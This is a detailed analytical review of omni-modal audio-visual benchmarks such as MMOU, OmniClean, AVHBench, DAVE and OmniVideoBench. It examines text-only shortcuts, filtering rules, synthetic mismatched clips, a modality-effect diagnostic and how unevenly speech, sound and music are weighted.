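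*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

With four options, *c* is 0.25. By this formula, the share of questions that MiMo-V2.5 could answer without guessing was about 7% with sound alone, 2% with pictures alone and 42% with both. Even if the first two groups did not overlap, they would cover only 9% of the questions, leaving about a third of the benchmark that this model could answer only with both inputs. The formula is crude, because models often rule out some options and guess among the rest, but the gap between 9% and 42% is too wide for this to matter much.

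### Does MMOU strictly require both inputs?

Goel and colleagues say that every skill in their MMOU benchmark requires evidence from more than one modality, and that their text-only results confirm "minimal textual biases". The table gives their main multiple-choice scores, with the same question text and ten options in every condition.

| Input besides the text | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
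| none | random guessing | 10.0 |
| none | Qwen3-235B | 37.5 |
| none | GPT-5.2 | 40.7 |
| sound | Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.7 |
| sound | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | 35.6 |
| pictures | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 44.0 |
| sound and pictures | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 31.3 |
| sound and pictures | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct | 46.0 |
| sound and pictures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.2 |
| sound and pictures | people | 84.3 |

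The text-only scores do not support the claim of minimal bias. Qwen3-235B scored almost four times the chance level from text alone, beating Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which received the whole clip. GPT-5.2 scored higher still from text alone. On videos longer than 30 minutes, it scored 39.7%, less than six points below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 45.6% with both sound and picture.

A model could score about 40% on MMOU by always using the text to narrow the ten options down to two or three and then guessing, so this score does not mean that the text fully answers 40% of the questions. But such a model would still be using clues that have nothing to do with the video.

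Some of these clues may come from how the options were written. People wrote the questions and correct answers, and a language model then wrote nine wrong options while leaving the correct one close to its original wording. A text-only model may detect the difference in style. The answer's position is a less likely clue because Goel and colleagues shuffled the options five times for each question and took the most frequent choice, although the last option is correct in 19.6% of the 15,000 test questions, almost twice the expected share.

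Another result suggests that the two text-only models used clues in the answer options. When Goel and colleagues also gave them written descriptions of each video's sound and pictures, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 33.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 40.7% to 28.1% for GPT-5.2. Four of the nine wrong options refer to things that happen in the video, so a description can make them more convincing. The descriptions may also have contained errors or left out details needed to answer the questions.

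The single-input scores don't show whether the questions strictly need both sound and picture. After the correction for guessing, now with a chance level of 10%, Qwen3-VL-32B scored about 38% with only the pictures and Qwen3-Omni about 28% with only the sound. These add up to 66%, more than the 60% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with both. On these averages alone, one input may have been enough for every question Gemini could answer without guessing.

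That extreme case is unlikely. If both single-input groups contain the questions that text-only models can answer, they must overlap heavily and together cover far less than 60%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is a stronger model than the ones that received a single input, so some of its lead may come from better processing of images or sound. Testing Gemini on the same questions without sound would be much more informative.

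Many of MMOU's questions probably require both sound and picture, but neither its annotation process nor its published scores establish how many. Annotators were instructed to test video and audio understanding at the same time. A second group then audited a fifth of the questions for relevance, grammar, skill type and correctness, but the audit criteria did not include whether a question needed both inputs.

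### Removing questions that pictures alone can answer

In *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026), the StepFun-Audio Team tried to rid existing benchmarks of questions that a model can answer from the picture alone. The team gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking each question with its image or video, but without sound. For videos, the model received two frames per second, up to 120 frames. It tried every question 16 times, with random variation between attempts, and the team removed the question if any attempt was correct.

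The team then tested models on the original and reduced sets in separate runs. The table covers the seven filtered benchmarks, and its last three columns give accuracy before and after filtering, in percent. IntentBench concerns people's intentions, emotions and deception, and Video-Holmes uses suspense films. The UNO-Bench figures cover only 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions kept | Share removed | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, no sound | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking |
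|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 1,197 | 237 | 80% | 54.6 → 1.8 | 51.5 → 31.8 | 70.7 → 42.6 |
| UNO-Bench | 1,000 | 228 | 77% | 32.3 → 4.2 | 30.5 → 24.8 | 52.2 → 37.6 |
| IntentBench | 2,689 | 660 | 75% | 57.4 → 20.2 | 51.1 → 31.6 | 65.4 → 36.4 |
| WorldSense | 3,172 | 875 | 72% | 40.6 → 1.9 | 40.3 → 24.3 | 51.3 → 27.7 |
| OmniVideoBench | 1,000 | 318 | 68% | 29.3 → 2.1 | 33.7 → 29.3 | 39.0 → 31.3 |
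| OmniBench | 1,142 | 417 | 63% | 35.7 → 3.2 | 43.1 → 32.1 | 54.9 → 32.2 |
| Video-Holmes | 1,837 | 885 | 52% | 44.7 → 33.0 | 31.4 → 27.4 | 53.6 → 46.3 |

The shares removed are much too high as estimates of how many questions can be answered from the pictures. A model guessing at random on a four-option question has a 99% chance of being correct at least once in 16 independent attempts. On OmniVideoBench, for example, Qwen3-VL scored 29.3% in an ordinary run, only slightly above chance, but the filter removed 68% of the questions.

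Hu and colleagues used the opposite rule, counting only questions that every run answered correctly. Both teams used models from the same Qwen3 generation, so their results on the three benchmarks they share show how much the counting rule matters. The table gives the picture-only results in percent.

| Benchmark | Correct in all four runs (Hu and colleagues) | Correct in one ordinary run (StepFun-Audio) | Correct at least once in 16 attempts (StepFun-Audio) |
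|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 29.4 | 54.6 | 80.2 |
| WorldSense | 15.7 | 40.6 | 72.4 |
| OmniVideoBench | 12.1 | 29.3 | 68.2 |

The benchmarks rank in the same order under all three rules, so Daily-Omni is probably the easiest to answer from pictures and OmniVideoBench the hardest. The rate for each benchmark is much less certain. For WorldSense, it ranges from 16% to 72%, depending on the rule.

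The 16-attempt rule also affects which questions remain. If Qwen3-VL had made a fresh guess on each attempt, almost no questions would have been left. The remaining questions are largely ones on which it repeatedly chose wrong options, and in a new run it scored between 1.8% and 4.2% on five of the seven reduced sets, far below chance. Many of these questions may have pictures that suggest a wrong answer, and omni-modal models that interpret the pictures in the same way will also tend to choose it. Their lower scores therefore reflect both the loss of visual shortcuts and a higher concentration of misleading questions.

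Video-Holmes does not fit this pattern. Qwen3-VL scored 33.0% on questions it had failed 16 times each. With a one-in-three chance of success per attempt, 16 failures in a row would happen about once in 600 cases. Luck cannot explain the result, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the handling of answers. The team says it scored models under each benchmark's official settings and does not claim that the remaining questions cannot be answered without sound.

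The resulting collection, OmniClean, is also less thoroughly filtered than its name implies. Of its 8,551 questions from nine benchmarks, 4,931 (58%) come from two benchmarks that the team did not filter. The team kept all of AV-Odyssey because its answer options include sound clips, which a vision-language model cannot process. They also kept all of CG-AV-Counting, a test of counting in long videos, because they feared that a smaller set would give unstable scores. In the benchmarks they did filter, they did not check for questions that can be answered from sound alone.

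Filtering changes how models compare. On the full Daily-Omni, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct led Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 57.7% to 51.5%, but on the filtered set they scored 31.2% and 31.8%. On the filtered WorldSense, the four omni-modal models tested scored between 23.8% and 27.7%, too close to chance to show much about which was better.

The larger model's lead may have come from better vision and had little to do with combining inputs. Or the filter may have put Qwen3-Omni at a disadvantage, because removing the questions that Qwen3-VL answers correctly may hurt a model from the same generation more than an older one.

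The main result of *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* is that its small model, based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, slightly outperformed Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct on OmniClean as a whole. Repeating OmniClean's filtering with a vision-language model from another developer would show how much this result depends on the choice of filter.

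## Real recordings and synthetic clips

In a real recording, sound and picture usually support the same answer. A cello on screen comes with the sound of a cello, so a correct answer does not show whether the model used the audio or the video. Single-input tests remove one of the two, but this does not create a contradiction between them. Researchers who want to test contradictions usually have to make clips in which the sound and picture disagree.

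Audio-visual benchmarks use "synthetic" to describe several methods. Some swap the soundtracks of two videos or add an outside sound to a real video. Others rearrange events, remove the correct answer from the options, turn a written question into speech or images, or generate the picture with AI.

### Swapped soundtracks

The synthetic clips in Music-AVQA add variety. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) instead recombines videos to test whether one input, audio or video, makes a model report things that are not in the other, such as barking when the dog on screen is silent.

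One benchmark uses captioned videos from two public collections, VALOR and AudioCaps. GPT-4 used the captions and a list of visible objects to sort the contents of each clip into things both seen and heard, things seen but silent, and things heard but out of view. Human annotators corrected the lists, and a program inserted the entries into question templates. Few real videos have sounds from out of view or several events at once, so the benchmark supplements its 1,106 real clips with 1,030 synthetic ones, each combining one video's images with another's soundtrack.

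AVHBench has three yes/no tasks, plus a fourth in which the model describes the clip:

- Is an object visible? The sound may mislead the model (1,136 questions).
- Is an object making a sound? The picture may mislead it (2,290 questions).
- Do sound and picture match? For half of the questions, the soundtrack comes from another video (1,876 questions).

These add up to 5,302 questions, although the paper's introduction gives 5,816. Half of the answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

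The original results, now out of date, cover six models from 2023 and 2024. PandaGPT did best on the first two tasks, with 58.5% and 61.3%. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost everything. After training on 87,624 questions produced by the same process, it scored 83.9% and 77.3% on those tasks but only 55.6% on matching. Its earlier low scores on the first two tasks were therefore largely due to its training.

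*AVI-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same three kinds of task, with 250 questions for each. The table gives accuracy in percent. The human scores come from six people who answered a subset of the questions.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it visible? (sound may mislead) | 86.4 | 82.4 | 97.0 |
| Is it audible? (picture may mislead) | 80.8 | 77.6 | 99.5 |
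| Do sound and picture match? | 76.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 |

Wang and colleagues then removed the misleading input from the first two tasks, which should raise scores if conflict causes the errors. Without the picture, Baichuan-Omni rose from 54.4% to 72.4% on the audible task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 70.8% to 77.2%. The paper describes gains for most models, but its results show them for 14 of 27 models on the visible task and 13 of 27 on the audible task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about two points on each task, which is within the sampling error for 250 questions.

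Conflict probably did not cause some of the losses. GPT-4o-mini's score on the audible task fell from 34.8% to 8.0% when it no longer had the picture. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably refused to answer or gave answers that the scoring software could not use.

Scores on AVHBench also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, collected results from several papers that try to improve Qwen2.5-Omni. The unmodified model's reported accuracy on the audible task ranges from 66.7% to 77.4%. That 10.7-point spread is larger than the best gain in those papers, 9.9 points, so only scores from the same paper are safe to compare.

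### Sounds added to real video

Swapping a whole soundtrack changes what a model hears but gives little control over timing. Radevski, Popordanoska and colleagues (2025), in *DAVE*, kept the original soundtrack and added a sound at a chosen moment. They built each of their 2,426 items as follows:

1. Take a first-person video of everyday activity, such as cooking, for which annotators have already marked the start and end of each action.
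2. Select a stretch of up to 60 seconds with four successive actions.
3. Choose an action and play a sound over it, such as a siren or a dog's bark. The sound fades in and out over 0.3 seconds.
4. Ask which action takes place when the siren is heard.

The picture shows four possible actions, and only the sound indicates which one is correct. Two other question types test whether the model notices that a sound is missing. One has no added sound, and the other has a different sound from the one in the question. The correct option for both is "none of the above". The table gives accuracy in percent.

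| | All questions | Sound present | No sound added | Different sound added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (five volunteers) | 84.7 | 85.8 | 79.5 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8 | 59.9 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.5 | 54.4 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.2 | 55.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o (separate audio and video steps) | 27.4 | 17.3 | 60.1 | 93.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 23.3 |

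These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is still useful for interpreting other benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely chose "none of the above" when the sound was absent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in fewer than a third of those cases. GPT-4o chose "none of the above" for 65% of all questions, which explains its 93.1% score better than accurate audio perception does.

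Because the team knew what they had put into each clip, they could also test the parts of the task separately. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised 73.1% of the actions when shown each one alone. Among the clips where it recognised the action, identified the sound and put the events in order, it matched the sound to the action in only 65.0%. In the other 35.0%, it apparently had the information it needed but failed to combine it.

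The construction also gave models a way to guess the answer without the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 37.1% from the picture alone, well above chance. Radevski and colleagues suspect that the length of the actions revealed the answer. They added sounds only to actions of at least 3.5 seconds, so a model could do well by choosing a long one. Their filtering may also have helped the Gemini models, because the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to discard clips in which the action was hard to recognise.

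### Questions with no correct answer

In AVTrustBench, many questions cannot be answered at all. Chowdhury and colleagues adapted existing datasets into nine tasks, which fall into three groups:

- About 350,000 samples have a fault in the clip or the options. Either the correct option is missing, all the options are irrelevant, or the picture or the sound comes from another video.
- About 218,000 concern order and attributes. Some join two videos and ask which event came first, and others reverse the order of the sounds but leave the picture alone. A third kind offers options with the same words in a different order, such as which of two animals is bleating and which is screaming.
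- About 42,000 lack either the sound or the picture, although the question needs both.

The 13 models in the paper, all from 2024 or earlier, did poorly. GPT-4o had the best results on the first group when "none of the above" was an explicit option. On questions about whether something is present, it scored 36.3% when the correct option was missing and 51.0% when every option was irrelevant. On questions about timing, it scored 15.9% and 28.9%, respectively. When the team reversed the order of the sounds, all 13 models scored between 25.5% and 30.7%.

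A high score on the first group would not prove much by itself, because a model that rejected every question would get nearly all of that group right without using the clip, much as GPT-4o did on two parts of DAVE. Researchers therefore need to include ordinary questions in the same test, so that a model loses points for rejecting a question it should have answered.

### Written questions as speech, images or video

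The constructed examples so far put sound and picture in conflict. *Omni×R* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the information the same and changes only its form. It uses 100 questions from each of the 14 subject categories in MMLU-Pro, a written test with up to ten options per question, for 1,400 in total. A model that reasons equally well from every kind of input should get the same score in each form.

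For the image version, a program writes the question in black on a white background. For speech, a language model rewrites equations so they can be spoken, and a speech generator reads the result aloud. For video, the program splits the question into words and shows one or a few per frame, at one frame per second. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means the team could not test that form.

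| Form of the question | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.5 | 69.9 | 71.5 |
| Image | 57.3 | 36.3 | 60.1 |
| Speech | 56.6 | 53.9 | – |
| Video | 36.3 | 15.1 | 53.1 |

A second experiment, also from 2024, shows where the losses came from. The team told each model to transcribe the question and then answer from its transcription. Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered to 73.5% for images and 69.9% for speech, so it had been able to read and hear most questions but had not reasoned about them as it did with text. Its video score stayed low at 48.6%. GPT-4o's video score fell to 25.0% with the same method because it often failed to extract the text from the frames.

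Omni×R also includes 100 real clips from educational YouTube videos on mathematics, physics, chemistry and coding. On these, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86% with text, 78% with images, 71% with audio and 64% with video. The 22-point drop from text to video was about half as large as in the synthetic part. In a real lesson, one frame often shows the whole problem, whereas in the synthetic videos the model has to collect it word by word. The synthetic result therefore exaggerates how hard video is in practice. Some of the speech in the real clips is also synthetic, because the team generated it whenever the original audio left out information needed for the answer.

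Neither part tests whether a model can match a sound to a visible event. The spoken and written questions contain the same words, so a model has no separate information to combine.

### Video from a generative model

*video-SALMONN-o1* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RivaBench, a video benchmark that includes SynthDec, a task in which the model has to decide whether a clip is synthetic. SynthDec has 100 clips made with a generative model and 100 real clips that people chose for their similar content. The clips average eight seconds. Possible clues include distorted objects and movements that break the laws of physics. Since only the picture is generated, SynthDec results show little about how well a model understands sound.

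Sun and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of clips labelled synthetic that are synthetic) with recall (the share of synthetic clips that the model finds). The best F1 score among 2024 models was 40.0%, from Gemini 1.5 Pro with step-by-step reasoning. Its recall was 34% and its precision 49%, so it flagged 34 synthetic clips and about 35 real ones as synthetic and could not tell the two apart. GPT-4o without reasoning had a lower F1 score, 34.1%, but was better at distinguishing them, because it flagged 21 synthetic clips and only about two real ones.

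Labelling all 200 SynthDec clips as synthetic would give an F1 score of 66.7%, higher than that of any model in the paper. F1 scores on SynthDec therefore need to be reported with precision and recall.

### Measuring the effect of each input

A conflicting clip shows which input a model followed in that case. To measure how strongly each input affects the answer, researchers need to test more than one combination of inputs. Ma and Lin developed the factorized modality diagnostic for this purpose in 2026.

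The method uses two real samples that share a question but have different answers. Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?" Sample A has the picture and sound of a cello, so the answer is "yes", while sample B has those of a trumpet, so the answer is "no". Combining each picture with each sound gives four clips, two original and two mismatched. Because the question is about sound, the correct answer should depend only on the sound.

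For each clip, Ma and Lin calculate a margin, *m*, from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

*m* = log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no)

A positive margin means the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no". With natural logarithms, a margin of 1 means "yes" is about 2.7 times as probable as "no". In the formulas below, *m*(A,B) is the margin when the picture comes from sample A and the sound from sample B.

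- Sound effect = ½ × [(*m*(A,A) − *m*(A,B)) + (*m*(B,A) − *m*(B,B))]
- Picture effect = ½ × [(*m*(A,A) − *m*(B,A)) + (*m*(A,B) − *m*(B,B))]
- Interaction = ½ × [*m*(A,A) − *m*(A,B) − *m*(B,A) + *m*(B,B)]

The sound effect is the average change in the margin when only the sound changes. The picture effect is the average change when only the picture changes. The interaction measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. Removing the picture would show the effect of the sound in only one condition, so it could not reveal this dependence.

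The table is an invented example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Invented margins | Sound of a cello (A) | Sound of a trumpet (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a cello (A) | +3 | +1 |
| Picture of a trumpet (B) | −1 | −5 |

The sound effect is ½ × [(3 − 1) + (−1 + 5)] = 3. The picture effect is ½ × [(3 + 1) + (1 + 5)] = 5. The interaction is ½ × (3 − 1 + 1 − 5) = −1, because changing the sound moves the margin by 2 when the cello is visible and by 4 when the trumpet is.

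This invented model answers correctly on both original clips, so it would score 100% on a test with only real recordings. On both mismatched clips, it answers from the picture and is wrong. It reports a cello sound when a trumpet plays and reports none when a cello plays.

Ma and Lin summarise the balance in a Shortcut Index, the size of the picture effect divided by the combined size of both effects. In the example, it is 5/8, or 0.625. The ideal is 0 for a question about sound and 1 for a question about the picture.

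The diagnostic was applied to yes/no questions from Music-AVQA. The table covers 65 questions about sound and 27 about the picture, with two pairs of samples for each. The two effects are for the questions about sound. HumanOmniV2 is a version of Qwen2.5-Omni with extra training in reasoning.

| Model | Sound effect | Picture effect | Index, questions about sound (ideal 0) | Index, questions about the picture (ideal 1) |
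|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| HumanOmniV2 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

When the question was about sound, the picture affected the models' answers about as much as the sound did. The picture's share of the effect was much larger when the question was about the picture, so the models did not ignore the question. The interaction between picture and sound was negative for every model but smaller than either main effect.

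Further training did not remove the shortcut. Ma and Lin tried six forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good responses. Three of them used a judge to reward good descriptions of the input and had results for all 65 questions. All three increased the picture effect. Rewarding correct answers alone also increased it. That makes sense if sound and picture agree in the training clips, because an answer based on the wrong input then earns the same reward.

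Training on all four combinations worked much better. The team labelled each clip by the input the question was about, so neither the other input nor the mismatch could predict the answer. On 128 new questions about sound, the index of a model based on Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and its written answers to mismatched clips followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. When the team removed inputs during training instead of swapping them, the index stayed about twice as high as with all four combinations.

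The index has limits. It uses absolute values for each question, so random variation in the picture effect raises it instead of cancelling out. After training, the average picture effect on the first 65 questions was close to zero, but the index was still about 0.19. The method also requires the model's answer probabilities and pairs of samples with the same question. For a question that needs both inputs, such as whether the cello in the video is always playing, a mismatched clip has no known correct answer.

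### Control, realism and training data

One argument against synthetic clips is that they test situations that may never arise in real use. For example, a siren rarely sounds for exactly as long as someone takes to open a drawer. In ordinary video, a visible cello is also good evidence about a faint sound, so using the picture is reasonable. A model that does poorly on mismatched clips may still do well on real ones.

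For the models that Ma and Lin studied, however, the two were connected. After the models were trained on all four combinations, their accuracy on questions about sound rose from 64.2% to 72.3% on the original, unaltered Music-AVQA clips. Practice with the same dataset could explain part of this gain, but accuracy also rose by 14 points on original clips from AVQA, which the team had not used for training. Relying less on the picture apparently helped with real recordings as well.

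Editing can also give away the answer. In AVHBench's matching task, only the mismatched clips have replaced soundtracks, so a model that detected signs of editing could answer correctly without understanding the audio or the video. Researchers can reduce this risk by editing clips for both answers, as Ma and Lin did by using every sound in both an original and a mismatched clip.

Real recordings avoid these artefacts and are more representative, but their sound and picture are correlated. They also risk contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the test material during training. Chen and colleagues first considered building Omni×R from GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, but decided against it when Gemini 1.5 Pro scored over 99% on the written version. A model that remembers a problem may need only a few words of the spoken version to answer correctly, which would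 hide poor speech recognition.

They chose MMLU-Pro because it came out after the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that they tested, which makes it less likely that the model saw the questions in training. It could still have seen some of the material, because MMLU-Pro extends an older test, MMLU. MMLU-Pro also came out before GPT-4o-mini, and they suspect that OpenAI may have optimised that model for it. The release date offers no protection for models trained since then.

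Benchmarks of real video can rely on dates in the same way, by using clips uploaded after a model's training data was collected. New questions about old videos protect less well, since a model may know the video from its title, comments or subtitles. Recent uploads have to be replaced as new models appear, which makes scores from different editions hard to compare. Benchmarks can also use newly recorded material, as UNO-Bench does for most of the speech in its combined questions.

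Synthetic clips can also be contaminated, because most are made from public datasets. But if a model has memorized the original video, it will probably associate it with the original soundtrack, so on a clip with swapped audio this is more likely to lead to a wrong answer than a right one.

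## Speech, environmental sound and music

OmniVideoBench and LVOmniBench test mostly speech, although both also list environmental sound and music among their audio types. A model's overall score on either therefore mainly reflects how well it handles what people say.

### What each type carries

Speech conveys explicit meaning in words that software can transcribe. Environmental sounds, such as a bang or a closing door, come from events that happen at a particular moment, and their source is often on screen. Music conveys mood and structure, such as a change of tempo or a shift from calm to tense.

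Models can answer some questions about speech, environmental sound and music without using the audio. They can read spoken words in subtitles, guess a sound from the object that made it, and guess the mood of the music from faces and lighting. If a model scores lower on one type of audio than on another, it may process that type poorly, or the questions may offer fewer shortcuts.

### How unequal the shares are

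The table gives the number of questions for each audio type, with its share of the benchmark.

| Audio type | OmniVideoBench | LVOmniBench |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 762 (76.2%) | 763 (75.2%) |
| Environmental sound | 147 (14.7%) | 114 (11.2%) |
| Music | 91 (9.1%) | 137 (13.5%) |

The two papers list the audio types in different orders. *OmniVideoBench* gives 762:147:91 for speech, sound and music, while Tao and colleagues give 763:137:114 for speech, music and sound. Tao and colleagues' results confirm their order. Weighting Gemini 3 Flash's three scores using 137 music and 114 sound questions gives its published accuracy of 59.0%, whereas swapping those two counts gives 59.3%.

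Tao and colleagues say the split reflects how common speech is in real videos. That is a good reason for the imbalance if the benchmark is meant to predict how a model will do on ordinary videos. The split also means that progress on music barely changes the overall score. On OmniVideoBench, a 10-point gain on music questions raises the total by 0.9 points, while the same gain on speech raises it by 7.6.

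### Accuracy by audio type

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 61.66% on OmniVideoBench's speech questions, 57.72% on sound and 38.46% on music. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported more recent results in *OmniReasoning* and also trained their own model, OmniReasoning-30B-A3B. The first two rows of the table are from *OmniVideoBench* and the others are from *OmniReasoning*. The last column is the unweighted average of the three question types, and all values are percentages.

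| Model | Speech | Sound | Music | Published average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.7 | 57.7 | 38.5 | 58.9 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 64.1 | 55.2 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.5 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 60.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 53.3 | 64.9 | 42.3 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
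| MiMo-V2.5 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| OmniReasoning-30B-A3B | 52.0 | 46.3 | 39.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 43.0 | 42.9 | 33.0 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking | 38.5 | 37.2 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 34.0 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the equal-weight average is (61.66 + 57.72 + 38.46) / 3 = 52.6%, more than six points below the published 58.9%. Neither average is more correct, because the published one estimates accuracy on a mix of mostly speech questions, while the equal-weight one treats speech, environmental sound and music as equally important. The choice can affect comparisons between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 3.0 Flash by 3.8 points in the published averages, but by less than half a point with equal weights.

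The small number of music questions also makes the music scores imprecise. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy has a 95% margin of error of 10.0 points for music (*p* = 0.3846, *n* = 91), 8.0 for sound and 3.5 for speech. Its 23-point gap between speech and music is too large to attribute to chance, but the four-point gap between speech and sound could easily be due to chance.

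The two papers report different average scores for Gemini 3 Pro, which *OmniVideoBench* calls Gemini 3.0 Pro. *OmniVideoBench* reports 61.8%, while Lin and colleagues report 55.5%, entirely because the model's speech score is lower in their results. As a result, music is the model's weakest audio type in *OmniVideoBench* but its strongest in the results of Lin and colleagues. Both teams used the same questions, so they probably ran the model differently, perhaps with different prompts, frame rates or reasoning settings.

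The results for Gemini 3.5 Flash contain another inconsistency. Weighting its scores for the three types by the number of questions gives an average of 68.8%, 2.3 points above the published average. This may be because the scores by type leave out questions the model failed to answer.

Even so, music is the weakest type in nine of the table's ten rows. Speech is not always the strongest, since Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored almost 12 points higher on sound than on speech, a difference too large to be explained by the margins of error.

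### Why music scores are low

*OmniVideoBench* attributes the low music scores to the fact that a model has to infer what a musical mood implies, whereas speech has explicit meaning and a noise often matches a visible event.

Tests with and without sound suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, got little from music or environmental sound. Adding the soundtrack raised its accuracy by 12.2 points on speech questions, from 31.0% to 43.2%, but by only 3.6 points on environmental sound and 4.4 on music, both within the margin of error.

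Music questions may also be harder for people. The team gave questions that required musical knowledge to two experts and divided the rest among graduate students. It reports an overall human accuracy of 82.69% but no separate figure for music.

Audio-only tests provide some evidence that music is difficult even without a picture. In *AudioCapBench* (2026), 13 models from Google and OpenAI described clips of speech, environmental sound and music, and received scores from 0 to 10. Eleven models scored lowest on music, and ten scored highest on speech. The clips may have differed in difficulty between the three types, so this is only weak evidence about how well the models hear each type.

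"Music" is also a broad label. *AVMeme Exam* (2026), which uses well-known internet clips, separates songs from other music. Models did best on speech, followed by songs, other music and sound effects. GPT-4o and Music Flamingo, an audio model built for music, scored about 60–65% on speech and songs but only 35–45% on other music and sound effects. Models may be able to answer questions about songs from the lyrics, so a benchmark that includes songs in its music category could overstate how well models understand the music itself.

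Questions about music without words also vary, so two benchmarks that both list music may have little in common. In *HumMusQA* (2026), models did better on genre, mood and the purpose of a piece than on harmony, melody and performance. Many questions in Music-AVQA are instead about which instruments are playing or which is louder.

### What a transcript can replace

Researchers can measure how much of a benchmark depends on spoken words by running a model on the silent video, the video with a transcript, and the video with its original sound. The gain from the transcript shows how much the words help. Any further gain from the original sound comes from what the transcript leaves out or gets wrong.

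*OmniVideoBench* used the speech recognition model Voxtral-Mini-3B to produce the transcripts, which clearly improved the results of all four models over silent video. The paper also compared audio types for Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that transcripts helped with speech but very little with sound and music.

Hu and colleagues also tested MiMo-V2.5 on EvaOmni using video with a transcript. The model scored 48.7%, compared with 26.8% for silent video and 56.8% for video with audio. The transcript thus provided almost three quarters of the 30 points that the soundtrack added. Hu and colleagues suggest that noises, tone of voice, and errors in the transcript or its timestamps may explain the other 8.1 points.

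Tao and colleagues repeated the test on LVOmniBench, using transcripts from Gemini 2.5. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of their models.

| Model | Questions about | Silent video | Video and transcript | Video and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | speech | 46.5 | 54.2 | 60.7 |
| | sound | 53.5 | 48.8 | 60.6 |
| | music | 38.8 | 44.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | speech | 34.4 | 42.3 | 35.0 |
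| | sound | 34.2 | 50.1 | 42.1 |
| | music | 40.1 | 36.0 | 35.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | speech | 32.8 | 33.7 | 33.4 |
| | sound | 35.4 | 28.6 | 46.9 |
| | music | 32.8 | 27.1 | 34.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash did better with the original audio than with a transcript on speech, environmental sound and music. The difference on speech was 6.5 points, so even questions about speech may depend on more than the words.

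By contrast, the transcript raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on speech questions by 7.9 points, while the audio raised it by only 0.6. The audio contained the same words, so the model apparently failed to extract or use them over videos that average more than half an hour. A transcript can therefore help more than audio because a model processes audio poorly, so this result does not show that the words alone were enough to answer the questions.

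Transcripts raised Qwen3-Omni's score on sound questions by 15.9 points, which is harder to explain because transcripts normally leave out noises. Dialogue may have helped the model find the right moment in a long video. With only 114 questions, part of the gain could also be due to chance.

### How far a model can get on words alone

Near-human accuracy on a speech-heavy benchmark would not prove that a model understands noises or music. Suppose a model answers every speech question correctly from the transcript and pictures alone, and guesses on everything else. Speech questions make up 76.2% of OmniVideoBench, so with four options per question the model's expected score would be 76.2 + 0.25 × 23.8 = 82.2%, almost the same as the human score of 82.69%. On LVOmniBench it would be 81.4%. These are upper estimates, because real transcripts contain errors and some speech questions probably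 depend on tone of voice.

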